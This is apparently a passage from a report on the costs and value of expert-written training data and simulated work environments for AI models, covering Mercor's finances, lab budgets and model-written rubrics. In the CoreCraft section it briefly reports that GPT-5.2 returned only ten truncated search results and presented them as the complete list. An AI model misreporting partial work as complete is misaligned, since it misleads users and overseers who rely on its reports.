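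The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 of the prompts and kept the rest for testing. GPT-5-mini graded the answers, and the reward was the share of criteria met. Rewarding only perfect answers would have given the model much less to learn from, because a model that independently meets each of 19 criteria 95% of the time meets all of them 38% of the time.

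Two of the tests came from outside Surge AI. AdvancedIF, from Meta, tests complex instructions, and MultiChallenge tests conversations with several turns.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria met on the remaining Surge AI prompts | 57.9% | 73.4% |
| AdvancedIF | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| MultiChallenge | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, remembering earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |

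The largest gain was in remembering instructions over several turns, although every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that both tasks require keeping track of many conditions at once, but they have not tested this explanation.

The gains on outside tests make it unlikely that the model learned only the wording of Surge AI's criteria. But judge models also grade those tests, so an answer style that they score highly could raise all the results. The researchers read sample answers from before and after training and saw no systematic loss of quality. However, Mahmoud and colleagues found such a loss when they compared answers without the rubric, so a blind comparison by experts would be more convincing.

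The results come from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues have not measured how much results vary between runs. They point out that the trained model nearly matched a Qwen model about 60 times larger, which scored 73.9% on the Surge AI prompts. The comparison favors the trained model, because the larger one had no practice on such prompts and was an "Instruct" version, which answers directly, while the small one reasons first.

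Mehta and colleagues compared their result with one from Meta, where a team had trained a model on human-written prompts with model-written rubrics. Meta's model gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF, compared with 8.4 for Surge AI's model. They call this comparison "suggestive rather than controlled" because the two teams used different models and training methods. The difference is only 1.7 points, and random variation between runs might account for it. To find out whether the experts were necessary, the researchers would have to train the same model on rubrics that another model wrote.

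They also cite a study that found human-written rubrics were about 27 points more accurate than model-written ones when the same judge applied both. The study measured grading accuracy, so it doesn't show how much more a model learns from the better rubrics. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, training with physicians' rubrics worked about as well as training with rubrics that a model derived from a reference answer.

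### Practice in a simulated company

Many jobs involve looking things up and changing records as well as writing answers. To practise them, a model needs a training environment, which is a simulated workplace with tools, files and a scoring method. One for the paediatrician's job might be a copy of a clinic's records system filled with invented patients. The model would have to find the feverish boy's prescription, check whether he had taken any other medicine and book an appointment if he needed one. Programmers would build the system, and the paediatrician would supply realistic cases and describe a good result for each.

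Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, describe an environment that simulates the customer support department of an online shop for computer parts. It contains more than 2,500 records, such as orders, warranties and support tickets, and 23 tools for searching and changing them. Training works as follows:

1. The model receives a request, for example to find out why the parts in a customer's order don't fit together.
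2. It searches the records and uses other tools. Any change it makes, such as processing a return, remains in place for the rest of the attempt.
3. It writes a final answer, and a judge model marks this against an expert's rubric. The reward is the share of criteria met.
4. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, each in its own copy of the shop, and GRPO compares the rewards.

Some of the difficulty comes from how untidy real company records are. One task asks for all November orders of a certain product, but the search tool returns at most ten results at a time. GPT-5.2 received ten, going back only to 18 November, and reported them as the full list. In another case, a search for "Vortex Labs" finds nothing because the shop's records spell the name "VortexLabs". An employee would learn to notice such things within weeks and have little reason to publish them.

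The researchers trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, once on each of 1,000 tasks. They tested it on 150 other CoreCraft tasks, where an answer had to meet every criterion to pass, and on tests that other organisations wrote.

| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft tasks not used in training | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
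| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks with many kinds of software) | 18.8% | 25.6% |

The retail test resembles the training, so some improvement there is unsurprising. Toolathlon is more informative because its 108 tasks include work less like the training, such as grading coursework and managing servers. The number of tasks the model solved in all three runs rose from 10 to 19, so it became more reliable as well as more capable. It also took about 19% more steps per task, which makes each task more expensive to run.

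None of this shows how much the experts contributed. Mehta and colleagues leave comparisons with synthetic tasks, simpler rubrics and a less detailed company to future work. In ToolRL, an earlier project they mention, reinforcement learning on tool use carried over to unfamiliar tools, so practice with almost any tools might have produced part of the gain on Toolathlon. The experiment also covers only one model.

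Both Surge AI studies compare a trained model only with the same model before training. Neither tests what the same money would have achieved if spent on computing or on tasks written by another model.

### What an hour or a task costs

Labs pay vendors more than the pay rates that vendors advertise to contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of leaked financial documents, reports that Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors. Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

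If contractors' pay is the only direct cost, the price to a lab is the pay divided by one minus the margin. With a margin of 33%, the three rates given earlier lead to these prices:

| Worker | Hourly pay | Estimated price to the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Average Mercor contractor, late 2025 | $85 | $127 |
| Physician | $200 | $299 |
| Attorney, October 2026 | $400 | $597 |

A lab would therefore pay about $600, not $400, for the paediatrician's two hours of notes and reply. These figures are rough because the margin is a company-wide average and may differ between professions.

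Mercor expects its margin to reach 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, according to 茄子. At 56%, contractors would get at most 44 cents of each dollar a lab spends. Mercor could reach that margin by raising prices, cutting pay, or selling products that need less human work per dollar, such as an environment that several customers can use.

Prices for single tasks vary far more than hourly rates. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈* (许), a Chinese account of a discussion among analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the best software-engineering tasks for reinforcement learning now sell for more than $10,000 each. At the average price of $127 an hour, $10,000 would buy almost 80 hours of work. Such a task might include a working copy of a large program and tests that are hard to cheat, but buyers may also be paying for scarcity.

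### What vendors earn

Mercor's finances are the best documented. Its gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Gross revenue is everything customers pay, including what Mercor pays its contractors.

News reports often give annualized revenue instead, which scales a recent period's revenue up to a full year. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that Mercor's annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June 2026. That is about $167 million for the month, compared with an average of $102 million a month over the half-year. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies for investors, estimates that Mercor's annualized revenue rose from $34.6 million at the end of 2024 to $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion by the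 end of October 2026.

In November 2026, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. An undisclosed part of the money went to employees who sold shares. The valuation is less than seven times Sacra's estimate of Mercor's annualized revenue, but about 20 times its gross profit, assuming a 33% margin. Investors are therefore paying more for expected growth than for current earnings.

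Foody, who runs Mercor, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that more than five million experts in its network are getting paid to train models. The revenue figures suggest that most of them do very little work. Two thirds of $2 billion in revenue is $1.33 billion a year, or about $270 for each of five million people. At $85 an hour, the same sum would pay for 15.7 million hours, or about 8,000 people working full-time.

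The Information reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build general-purpose AI models. Mercor names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among its top customers. Losing such a customer can be expensive. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in the spring and had not resumed it by July, according to 茄子.

That month Mercor bought Deeptune, a startup that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for AI agents to practise in. Dina (2026), in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*, notes that Mercor's chief executive had personally invested in Deeptune, a possible conflict of interest. The purchase fits the demand for environments like CoreCraft but does not show that they work.

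Forbes estimated that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American vendors, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*. That averages $83 million per lab and covers data labelling in general, with no separate estimate for training environments. SemiAnalysis expects labs to budget more than $10 billion for data in 2026, as 许 reports, so the Chinese labs' purchases would be at most 5% of that.

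### What labs disclose

Labs have started to publish more about their finances because some are selling shares to the public. Two Chinese labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, began selling shares in January 2026, and Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in November to prepare for its own sale. Epoch AI has broken down all three labs' expenses for 2025, using official documents for the Chinese labs and press reports and projections from late 2025 for Anthropic.

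| Expenses in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing for research and training | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Computing for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including everything else | 48 | 72 |
| Everything else | included above | 86 | 48 |

The breakdown has no separate line for expert data. Unless the companies count purchased data as computing, it must fall under staff or everything else. Those two items together came to less than research computing at MiniMax ($134 million against $142 million), Z.ai ($120 million against $183 million) and Anthropic ($2.9 billion against $4.1 billion). Expert data can only have been part of the smaller sums, which also covered salaries and other costs.

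The table also gives a rough check on the Forbes estimate. At its rates, spending on everything else would come to about $115 million a year at MiniMax and $96 million at Z.ai. If either is among the six labs and spent the average of $83 million on American data, it would have had little left for marketing, offices and other costs. The estimate is more plausible if larger companies do most of the buying, or if spending has risen sharply since 2025.

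According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Sacra gives $9.863 billion for the quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months. The 2026 figures include the cost of serving customers, so they overstate what Anthropic spent on training.

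### Whether human data costs more than computing

Zhu and Kang argue in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* that data is now a larger expense than computing. They compared the total estimated 2024 revenue of the main data vendors, including Scale AI's $870 million, with the total computing cost of training six leading models from that year, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The vendors' revenue was about 3.1 times the computing cost.

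The two totals cover different things. Vendors' revenue includes everything customers bought in a year, whether or not it contributed to one of the six models. The computing total counts only the final training run of each model, leaving out failed runs, experiments, other models and the cost of building data centres. Zhu and Kang say they are comparing marginal costs, but the title of their post is easy to read as a claim about total spending.

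Zhu and Kang also report that data costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, while computing costs grew 1.3-fold. They explain that the 88-fold increase is largely due to Mercor, which started from almost nothing, and they don't expect such growth to continue. The figure can't describe the industry's total revenue, because that would mean all the vendors together earned at most a few tens of millions of dollars in 2023, a year before Scale AI alone earned $870 million.

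Zhu and Kang's best-known example is MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model from the Chinese lab MiniMax. Its reinforcement learning used about $500,000 of computing and about 140,000 training samples. They assume that a person would charge $100 to produce each sample, which is not a price MiniMax paid. At that rate, the samples would cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing.

The result also depends on how many of the samples people wrote for the purpose. Let h be that share and c the price of each such sample. Then

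data cost / computing cost = 140,000 × h × c / 500,000 = 0.28 × h × c

This table gives the ratio for several prices and shares:

| Price per sample | 1% made by paid people | 10% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| $100 | 0.3 | 2.8 | 28 |
| $1,000 | 2.8 | 28 | 280 |

Zhu and Kang point out that even if their price of $100 per sample were ten times too high, the data would still cost almost three times as much as the computing. That holds only if MiniMax paid people to make every sample. At $100 each, the data would cost the same as the computing if people made 5,000 of the samples, or 3.6%. Zhu and Kang quote MiniMax's description of its data as "carefully selected", which suggests that at least some of it already existed. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero largely on exam and competition questions, and if MiniMax did the same, it may have paid for few new samples or none.

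The $100 price could also be much too low. At Mercor's average rate, $100 buys about 47 minutes of work, which may be enough to check an answer but not to write a hard task with a rubric. SemiAnalysis gives a price of $10,000 each for the best software-engineering tasks, and 50 tasks at that price would cost as much as all the computing in this training run.

A second example involves much smaller sums. SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database commands, needed $360 of computing and 600 annotated examples. At $100 each, the examples would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the computing. This conclusion is harder to overturn, because the examples would cost more than the computing at any average price above 60 cents. A lower price is possible if they came from an existing public collection.

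Both examples compare the cost of data only with the cost of the last stage of training. MiniMax released M1 during the first nine months of 2025 and spent $142 million on research computing over that period, so the $500,000 run was about 0.35% of the total. If the company spent $14 million on the model's data, the data would have cost 28 times as much as the run, but only about a tenth as much as the research computing.

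Industry figures for 2026 also suggest that labs spend much less on data than on computing. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing during the year, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic will have spent about $29 billion if its fourth quarter resembles its third. Their combined $79 billion is almost eight times SemiAnalysis's minimum estimate of $10 billion for all labs' data budgets. In 2025, about 60% of Anthropic's computing went into research and training. If that share applied to both companies in 2026, the $10 billion would be about a fifth of their spending on computing for research and training.

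Zhu and Kang's narrower claim may still be right. A lab that wants to teach a trained model a new skill, such as handling insurance claims, may well spend more on the experts than on the extra computing. But this comparison is a poor guide to the lab's whole budget, because it leaves out the billions spent developing a model good enough to teach.

### What a dollar of expert data returns

CoreCraft can serve as a worked example, although its costs here are guesses. If each of the 1,000 training tasks took four hours to write and review at $127 an hour, they would have cost about $508,000, not counting the work of building the simulated shop. The model gained 6.8 points on Toolathlon, so each point would have cost about $75,000. If each task took 20 hours, each point would have cost about $370,000.

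The computing was probably much cheaper. Sixteen attempts at 1,000 tasks make 16,000 attempts. If each used 30,000 tokens, the model processed 480 million tokens. GLM 4.6 uses 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and writing and then learning from a token takes about eight operations per parameter, so the total is

8 × 32 billion × 480 million ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations

A chip that performs 10^14 useful operations a second would need about 340 hours for this, or roughly $1,000 at $3 an hour. Reinforcement learning wastes much of a chip's time, so the actual cost might be 20 times higher. Even then, the expert tasks would have cost about 25 times as much as the computing.

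This makes the missing control more important. A comparison model with the same total budget could have had about 25 times as much additional computing. More training on the same tasks would probably help little, as Chen and colleagues found when they repeated mathematical problems. But the money could instead pay for a strong model to write tens of thousands of new tasks, discard the faulty ones and produce a rubric for each. The expert tasks would be a poor purchase if this approach raised the Toolathlon score by 6.8 points for $100,000, but a good one if it raised the score by only one point however much the lab spent.

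Other experiments can't settle which is closer to the truth. DeepSeek's researchers spent about $202,000 on computing to raise R1-Zero's AIME score by 62 points, or about $3,200 a point, but a point on a mathematics contest is not worth the same as a point on office tasks. They also started with existing questions that a program could mark, and no such collection exists for most office work.

A lab can reuse expert tasks to train later models, until those models solve nearly all of them. If the 1,000 CoreCraft tasks improved three successive models by the same amount, the cost per point of improvement would fall by two thirds. A lab can also set some tasks aside as a test, as Surge AI did with 75 of its instruction prompts.

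People sometimes cite the size of the market as proof that expert data works. Labs can test this privately, and they have bought more from Mercor each year, which is better evidence than a single purchase. Several of these labs are knowledgeable buyers with strong reasons to avoid waste.

But the amounts are small enough for labs to buy data without knowing whether it works. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion, according to Sacra. At that rate, a $508,000 set of tasks costs less than 0.001% of a year's revenue. A lab that thinks the tasks might improve its model even slightly has reason to buy them, even though it could not detect such a small effect in its sales afterwards.

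Vendors' revenue also includes payment for work that never improves a model. Mercor sells evaluation as well as training data, and it presumably charges for at least some of the work on projects that clients abandon, like Katya's. Its valuation is even less direct evidence of what the data adds, because it depends on what investors expect customers to buy in future.

Meta stopped buying expert data from Mercor while its competitors continued. Even a clear change in the performance of Meta's models after the break would not show what Mercor's experts had added, because Meta owns 49% of Scale AI and can buy expert data there.

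## How long labs will need human experts

Labs could stop buying expert data for three reasons. A task stops being useful once the model has learned to do it. Labs need no more tasks from a profession once they have covered the work its members do. And models might learn so well from other sources that experts don't have to teach them. Demand for experts could keep growing even if models learn each task quickly, because labs would need new tasks to replace the old ones and would also move on to new professions.

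### How quickly a task wears out

A model learns from a reinforcement learning task only while some of its attempts succeed and others fail, so the task is most useful while the model succeeds on roughly 10% to 90% of attempts.

METR's November 2026 report gives a rough idea of how fast models pass through this range. It measures tasks by the time a skilled person needs for them, and the length that models complete half the time is doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose a model that completes half of all ten-hour tasks completes 80% of two-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 1 to 1 on the longer tasks and 4 to 1 on the shorter ones, so they rise fourfold when a task is five times shorter. They would rise by the same factor if the task stayed the same and the model's reach became five times longer. Going from 10% to 90% success means going from odds of 1 to 9 to odds of 9 to 1, an 81-fold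 rise, which takes

(ln 81 / ln 4) × log₂ 5 × 3.6 ≈ 26 months

A batch of ten-hour tasks would then stay useful for a little over two years. A single task may go from nearly impossible to easy with one new model, and it stops being useful even sooner if a lab trains on it directly. METR's trend comes mostly from software tasks with checkable answers, so it may not hold for a doctor's or a lawyer's work.

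A task with a rubric loses its training value one criterion at a time. If all 16 replies to the father of the feverish boy say not to give another dose yet, that criterion adds three points to every score and cancels out when GRPO compares them. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) make rubrics harder for this reason in *RubricHub*. For example, a general check that a program is correct might become a requirement that it handles an unusual input without slowing down. With the harder criteria, even a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters earned only about 60% of the available points on average.

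Harder tasks cost more because experts have to search longer for something the model gets wrong. In Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, recorded in October 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Foody, Mercor's chief executive, when the legal scholar Cass Sunstein would no longer be able to stump the best models. Foody thought that in two or three years Sunstein might need a week to find a mistake. Cowen guessed six months. At $400 an hour, a 40-hour week spent finding one mistake would cost $16,000, so a lab could buy far fewer tasks and still spend more.

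### How much work is left to cover

Foody expects demand to grow for a long time. In November 2026 he argued that the need for specialised knowledge "compounds" as models improve, because every job will need its own AI agents. In the earlier interview he predicted that models would soon automate 50% to 75% of what experts do but struggle with the rest. He also said he would not be surprised if most high-end knowledge workers were training models within five years. The valuation of his company, Mercor, depends on forecasts like these. The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company also plans to open an office in Asia and hopes to win Chinese AI developers as clients.

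The company's best evidence is Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*. It starts from a US government list of 923 occupations and the 18,797 tasks that people in them do. A language model read the questions in 29 AI benchmarks and matched each one to the tasks it resembled. A task counts as covered if at least five questions match it, and an occupation counts if at least one of its tasks does. By this measure, the benchmarks cover 208 occupations, or 23%, but only 924 tasks, or 5%. Some groups of occupations are much better covered than others:

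| Group | Occupations covered |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 |
| Office and administration | 21 of 51 |
| Science | 15 of 60 |
| Education and libraries | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Benchmark makers have concentrated on occupations with large total wages. Their benchmarks cover lawyers' work well, for example, but hardly cover the work of legal secretaries and court clerks, which AI could affect just as much. Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover little or not at all.

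The map is a weaker guide to demand for training data than it seems. Mercor chose 29 public benchmarks that current models have not mastered, and limited how many could come from any one group of occupations. It acknowledges that an incomplete list makes coverage look lower than it is. Labs also train on private tasks, which a public map cannot show. They may not need separate tasks for every job, since practice in Surge AI's simulated computer-parts shop improved a model's results on quite different office work. The government's list also includes manual jobs, such as roofing, that a model working with text and software cannot do.

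Even taken at face value, the gap might not keep experts busy for long. If labs bought 100 training tasks for each of the 17,873 uncovered entries, they would need about 1.8 million tasks. At $127 an hour, these would cost $0.9 billion if each took four hours, or $4.5 billion if each took 20. Even the higher figure is less than half of the $10 billion that SemiAnalysis expects labs to budget for data in 2026. But Surge AI used 1,000 tasks for the customer support department of a single shop. At 1,000 tasks per entry, covering the list once would cost $9 billion to $45 billion, or up to four and a half years of the same budget.

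Foody himself gives a reason demand might eventually fall. He told Conversations with Tyler that people will increasingly "do things once". A banker who now repeats the same analysis for every client would teach it to an agent, much as a programmer writes software that many people use. If so, agents would need a lot of teaching in each profession at first and much less later. Demand for experts would last only if work kept changing, or if lower prices led people to ask for new kinds of work. Foody expects the second effect in software, but says the world may need only a limited amount of accounting.

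### Learning from experience

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading researchers in reinforcement learning, doubt that human teaching can take AI much further. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. They say that what AI can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science is "rapidly approaching a limit" (quoted in Crouse, 2025, *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*). Silver also objected, in a Heidelberg talk reported by Physics World, that giving a machine what people already know doesn't show how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

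Silver and Sutton have commercial interests of their own. Silver's startup, Ineffable Intelligence, is valued at $5 billion, according to *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026). Sutton has co-founded Oak Lab, which aims to build agents that keep learning from experience. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator. If Sutton and his co-founder are right, neither a vendor's simulated company nor a model's invented tasks can replace experience of the real world.

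AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that proves mathematical statements, started with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written. It then produced 100 million more through practice, and a program could check each one. The human proofs made up only about 0.1% of the total, but the system needed them to start.

For everyday goals, Silver and Sutton suggest measuring results in the world. An agent helping a user get fitter, for example, could learn from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Medical advice is harder to learn this way because the outcomes that matter most are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 children whose parents ask about a fever has a serious infection, and a careless reply that omits a warning sign delays treatment in half of those cases. One careless reply in 2,000 then causes harm. After 2,000 such replies, there is still a 37% chance that the agent has had no harm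 to learn from, and any harm it does learn from has happened to a real child. A paediatrician can spot the omission in the first reply.

Few researchers at the leading labs have published forecasts about demand for experts. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes four routes from AI that is generally as capable as people to AI that far surpasses them: larger models and more data, new technical approaches, better coordination among agents, and AI that improves itself. Only the first depends directly on more data, which need not come from people. The data vendor Scale AI replied to Silver and Sutton that moving to agents that can generate their own insights will take new infrastructure. A vendor could sell that infrastructure, so it might stay in business even if it needed fewer experts.

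### Feedback and tasks from models

Labs have been replacing some human judgments since 2022. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic describe how they trained a model to avoid harmful answers without asking people to label any answer as harmful:

1. The model answers a harmful request.
2. It criticises its answer by a written principle, such as avoiding help with illegal acts, and rewrites it.
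3. The researchers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
4. A model then compares pairs of new answers by the same kind of principle, and its choices train the reward model.

People wrote 16 principles instead of tens of thousands of labels. They still supplied the judgments about which answers were helpful.

Lee and colleagues at Google compared human and machine feedback in *RLAIF* (2023). They trained one model on people's preferences between summaries and another on a language model's preferences. Human evaluators then compared each model's summaries with those of a model without such training. They preferred the summaries from the model trained on human feedback 73% of the time and those from the model trained on machine feedback 71% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. In a test of harmless conversation, 88% of answers were harmless after training on machine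 feedback, against 76% after training on human feedback. Lee and colleagues estimated that a model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as people's.

These were summaries of forum posts and ordinary conversations, which most adults can judge, so the results are weak evidence about work that needs a specialist. They do suggest that general annotators would lose work first, as happened at Elon Musk's company xAI. In September 2025, Business Insider reported that xAI had laid off about 500 people, a third of its annotation team. Most were generalists. The company said it would expand its team of specialist tutors tenfold, in fields such as science, finance and medicine. xAI is only one company and may also have wanted to cut costs, but it moved its hiring towards work that models still did poorly.

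A model can also make its own tasks. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues trained a model that invents short computer programs and then solves puzzles about them. It predicts a program's output from its input, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program from examples. Running the code shows whether each answer is right, so nobody has to supply questions or answers.

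The model also earns a reward for proposing useful tasks. If it solves a share s of its attempts at a task, the reward for proposing that task is 1 − s, except that a task it never solves earns nothing. A task it solves in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, one it solves in seven earns 0.125, and one it solves in all eight earns nothing. The system therefore keeps producing tasks near the limit of the model's ability and replaces them as they become too easy.

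A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way gained about ten percentage points on average across tests of mathematics and programming. It did slightly better than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had collected. However, the base model had learned from human code and text. The method also works because a computer can run the programs. A model could just as easily invent a conversation with a worried father, but it would need something to judge the reply.

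### Rubrics written by models

A model that can write a good rubric removes part of that obstacle. The strongest evidence against relying on models to write rubrics is *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the source of the 27-point gap that Mehta and colleagues cite. The study collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one to the other. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and in some the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. People then wrote two to ten yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers.

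Several models judged which of two answers was better, first with no rubric, then with a rubric they had written themselves, and finally with the one written by humans. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

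More computation did not help. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when it wrote 32 rubrics for each request instead of four, and rewriting the rubrics several times made little difference. By contrast, giving another judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, eight human criteria instead of two raised its accuracy from 75.4% to 85.3%.

The models' rubrics mostly tested the wrong things. Depending on the method, they missed between 46% and 74% of the human criteria, and more than half of their own criteria matched no human one. In one case, a user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the model's rewarded a correct calculation from whatever rate the answer used. The result is about 291,000 at 3% a year and about 689,000 at 6%, so an answer could meet the model's criteria and still badly mislead the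 user.

The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues selected pairs that tend to fool a judge. They also did not train a model on either kind of rubric. Four other studies from 2026 are more favourable to model-written rubrics, but each measured something different.

*RubricHub* is the most impressive of them. Li and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese carmaker Li Auto, had several leading models write rubrics for about 110,000 questions. The models drafted rubrics from sample answers, merged them, and added criteria that distinguished exceptional answers from excellent ones. The researchers used the rubrics to select answers for fine-tuning and then as rewards. Training with these model-written rubrics taught a small, 14-billion-parameter model to give answers that meet physicians' criteria, which HealthBench measures. It scored 69.3, compared with 67.2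 for GPT-5 and 46.7 for the standard version of the same Qwen model.

However, the small model is not better at medicine than GPT-5, which scored 85.7% on the hardest part of GPQA against the small model's 58.5%. Some of the small model's HealthBench gain may also come from distillation, because it was first trained to imitate other models' best answers. Li and colleagues did show that rubric quality matters. On the same medical questions, training with their rubrics gave a score of 62.1, compared with 47.7 for the model-written rubrics from Gunjal and colleagues' earlier work. But they didn't train a model on expert-written rubrics for those questions, so the result shows how far a lab can get without experts but not what experts would have added.

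*GenRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write rubrics without further help from people. The model writes eight rubrics for each question, and another model writes an answer to satisfy each one. Every answer is then graded against all eight rubrics. A rubric earns a high reward if the answer written for it also scores well on the others, since a rubric that omits something important should lead to an answer that scores poorly on them. This works only if the rubrics have different gaps. If all eight omit other medicines containing paracetamol, for example, the grades won't reveal the omission.

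The researchers tested the method on 700 questions for which experts had already written rubrics. They had eight models answer each question, then ranked the answers once by the expert's rubric and once by the model-written one. The average rank correlation was 0.457. GPT-5.2 reached 0.434 without special training. The two rubrics ranked the same answer first in only about 36% of cases.

Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, got a similar correlation of 0.428 on four sets of tasks. Their method looks for gaps in a rubric by writing an answer that meets every criterion and asking another model what is still missing. They also trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on the rubrics, and its score on physicians' criteria rose by 20.5%. This was 4.5% higher than with the best competing automatic method, but they too had no comparison with a model trained on expert rubrics. They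 work for the data vendor Handshake and recommend that experts always review the rubrics. That advice suits Handshake's business, although a method that saves experts most of the writing could also reduce its sales.

A correlation of about 0.45 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two experts agree. If rubrics written separately by two physicians ranked the answers with a correlation of 0.5, a model would be almost as good as a second physician, but if the correlation were 0.9, the model would be far behind. Expert rubrics are also an imperfect standard, as the lawyers' weak results in *JudgmentBench* showed.

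Experts may also be more useful when they read answers than when they read rubrics. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) had a model add a plausible but harmful criterion to existing rubrics, then asked other models which version was better. DeepSeek-V4-Flash chose correctly 40% of the time when it read only the two versions of a HealthBench rubric, and 91% of the time when it compared answers written to fit each version. A criterion such as "lists all possible causes of the fever" sounds thorough, but a reply that meets it would frighten the father. The paediatrician might approve the criterion on a list but reject it once she saw such a reply. Yang and colleagues tested only model judges, so the method still needs to be tested with experts.

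Rubrics written by people can also help models write better ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) finds that model-written rubrics capture the general aim of a medical question but miss the detailed clinical criteria that physicians include. Showing a model the physicians' rubrics for similar questions made its own rubrics more like theirs. A lab could then pay experts for some rubrics in each field and have a model write the rest, which would reduce the expert hours per task but not eliminate them.

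### When the model is better than the expert

In some fields, models have already overtaken the people who might teach them. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics. The model got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of under $3 each. A world expert would typically need up to a day for each calculation. At $200 an hour, an eight-hour day costs $1,600, more than 500 times as much. Several of the model's answers looked wrong at first because the human solutions contained mistakes.

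Such mistakes matter more as a model improves. Suppose an expert's answer key is right 96% of the time, and the expert and the model make mistakes independently. If the model gets 30% of problems wrong, about 9% of the answers marked wrong are actually right. If it gets only 2% wrong, that share rises to about 66%, so most of the answers penalised in training would be correct. A lab could have two different models solve each problem and pay an expert only to settle disagreements, but this would miss any mistake that both models make.

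Models are well suited to physics problems with a definite answer. They are also improving quickly at judging which experiment to run next, which seems closer to the tacit skill that vendors say machines lack. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this judgment on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran them. Claude used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. METR also reports that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation.

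These results weaken Foody's claim that the last quarter of expert work will need people for a very long time. Another of his forecasts has held up better. In October 2025 he told Conversations with Tyler that he would be shocked if models could not handle very long tasks with many tools within a year. By November 2026, public models were completing half of METR's new tasks at lengths of up to 27 hours. But all these tests have results that someone can measure within days, such as a correct number or a faster program, so they don't show that a model can beat an expert at drafting a contract whose faults may take years to appear.

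Labs may still pay experts to test models that the experts can no longer teach. METR compares models with skilled people. At Mercor's estimated average price of $127 an hour, one person's attempt at a 27-hour task would cost about $3,400, and longer tasks will cost more. But testing takes far fewer tasks than training, so it could replace only part of the work experts do on training data.

### What people can still supply

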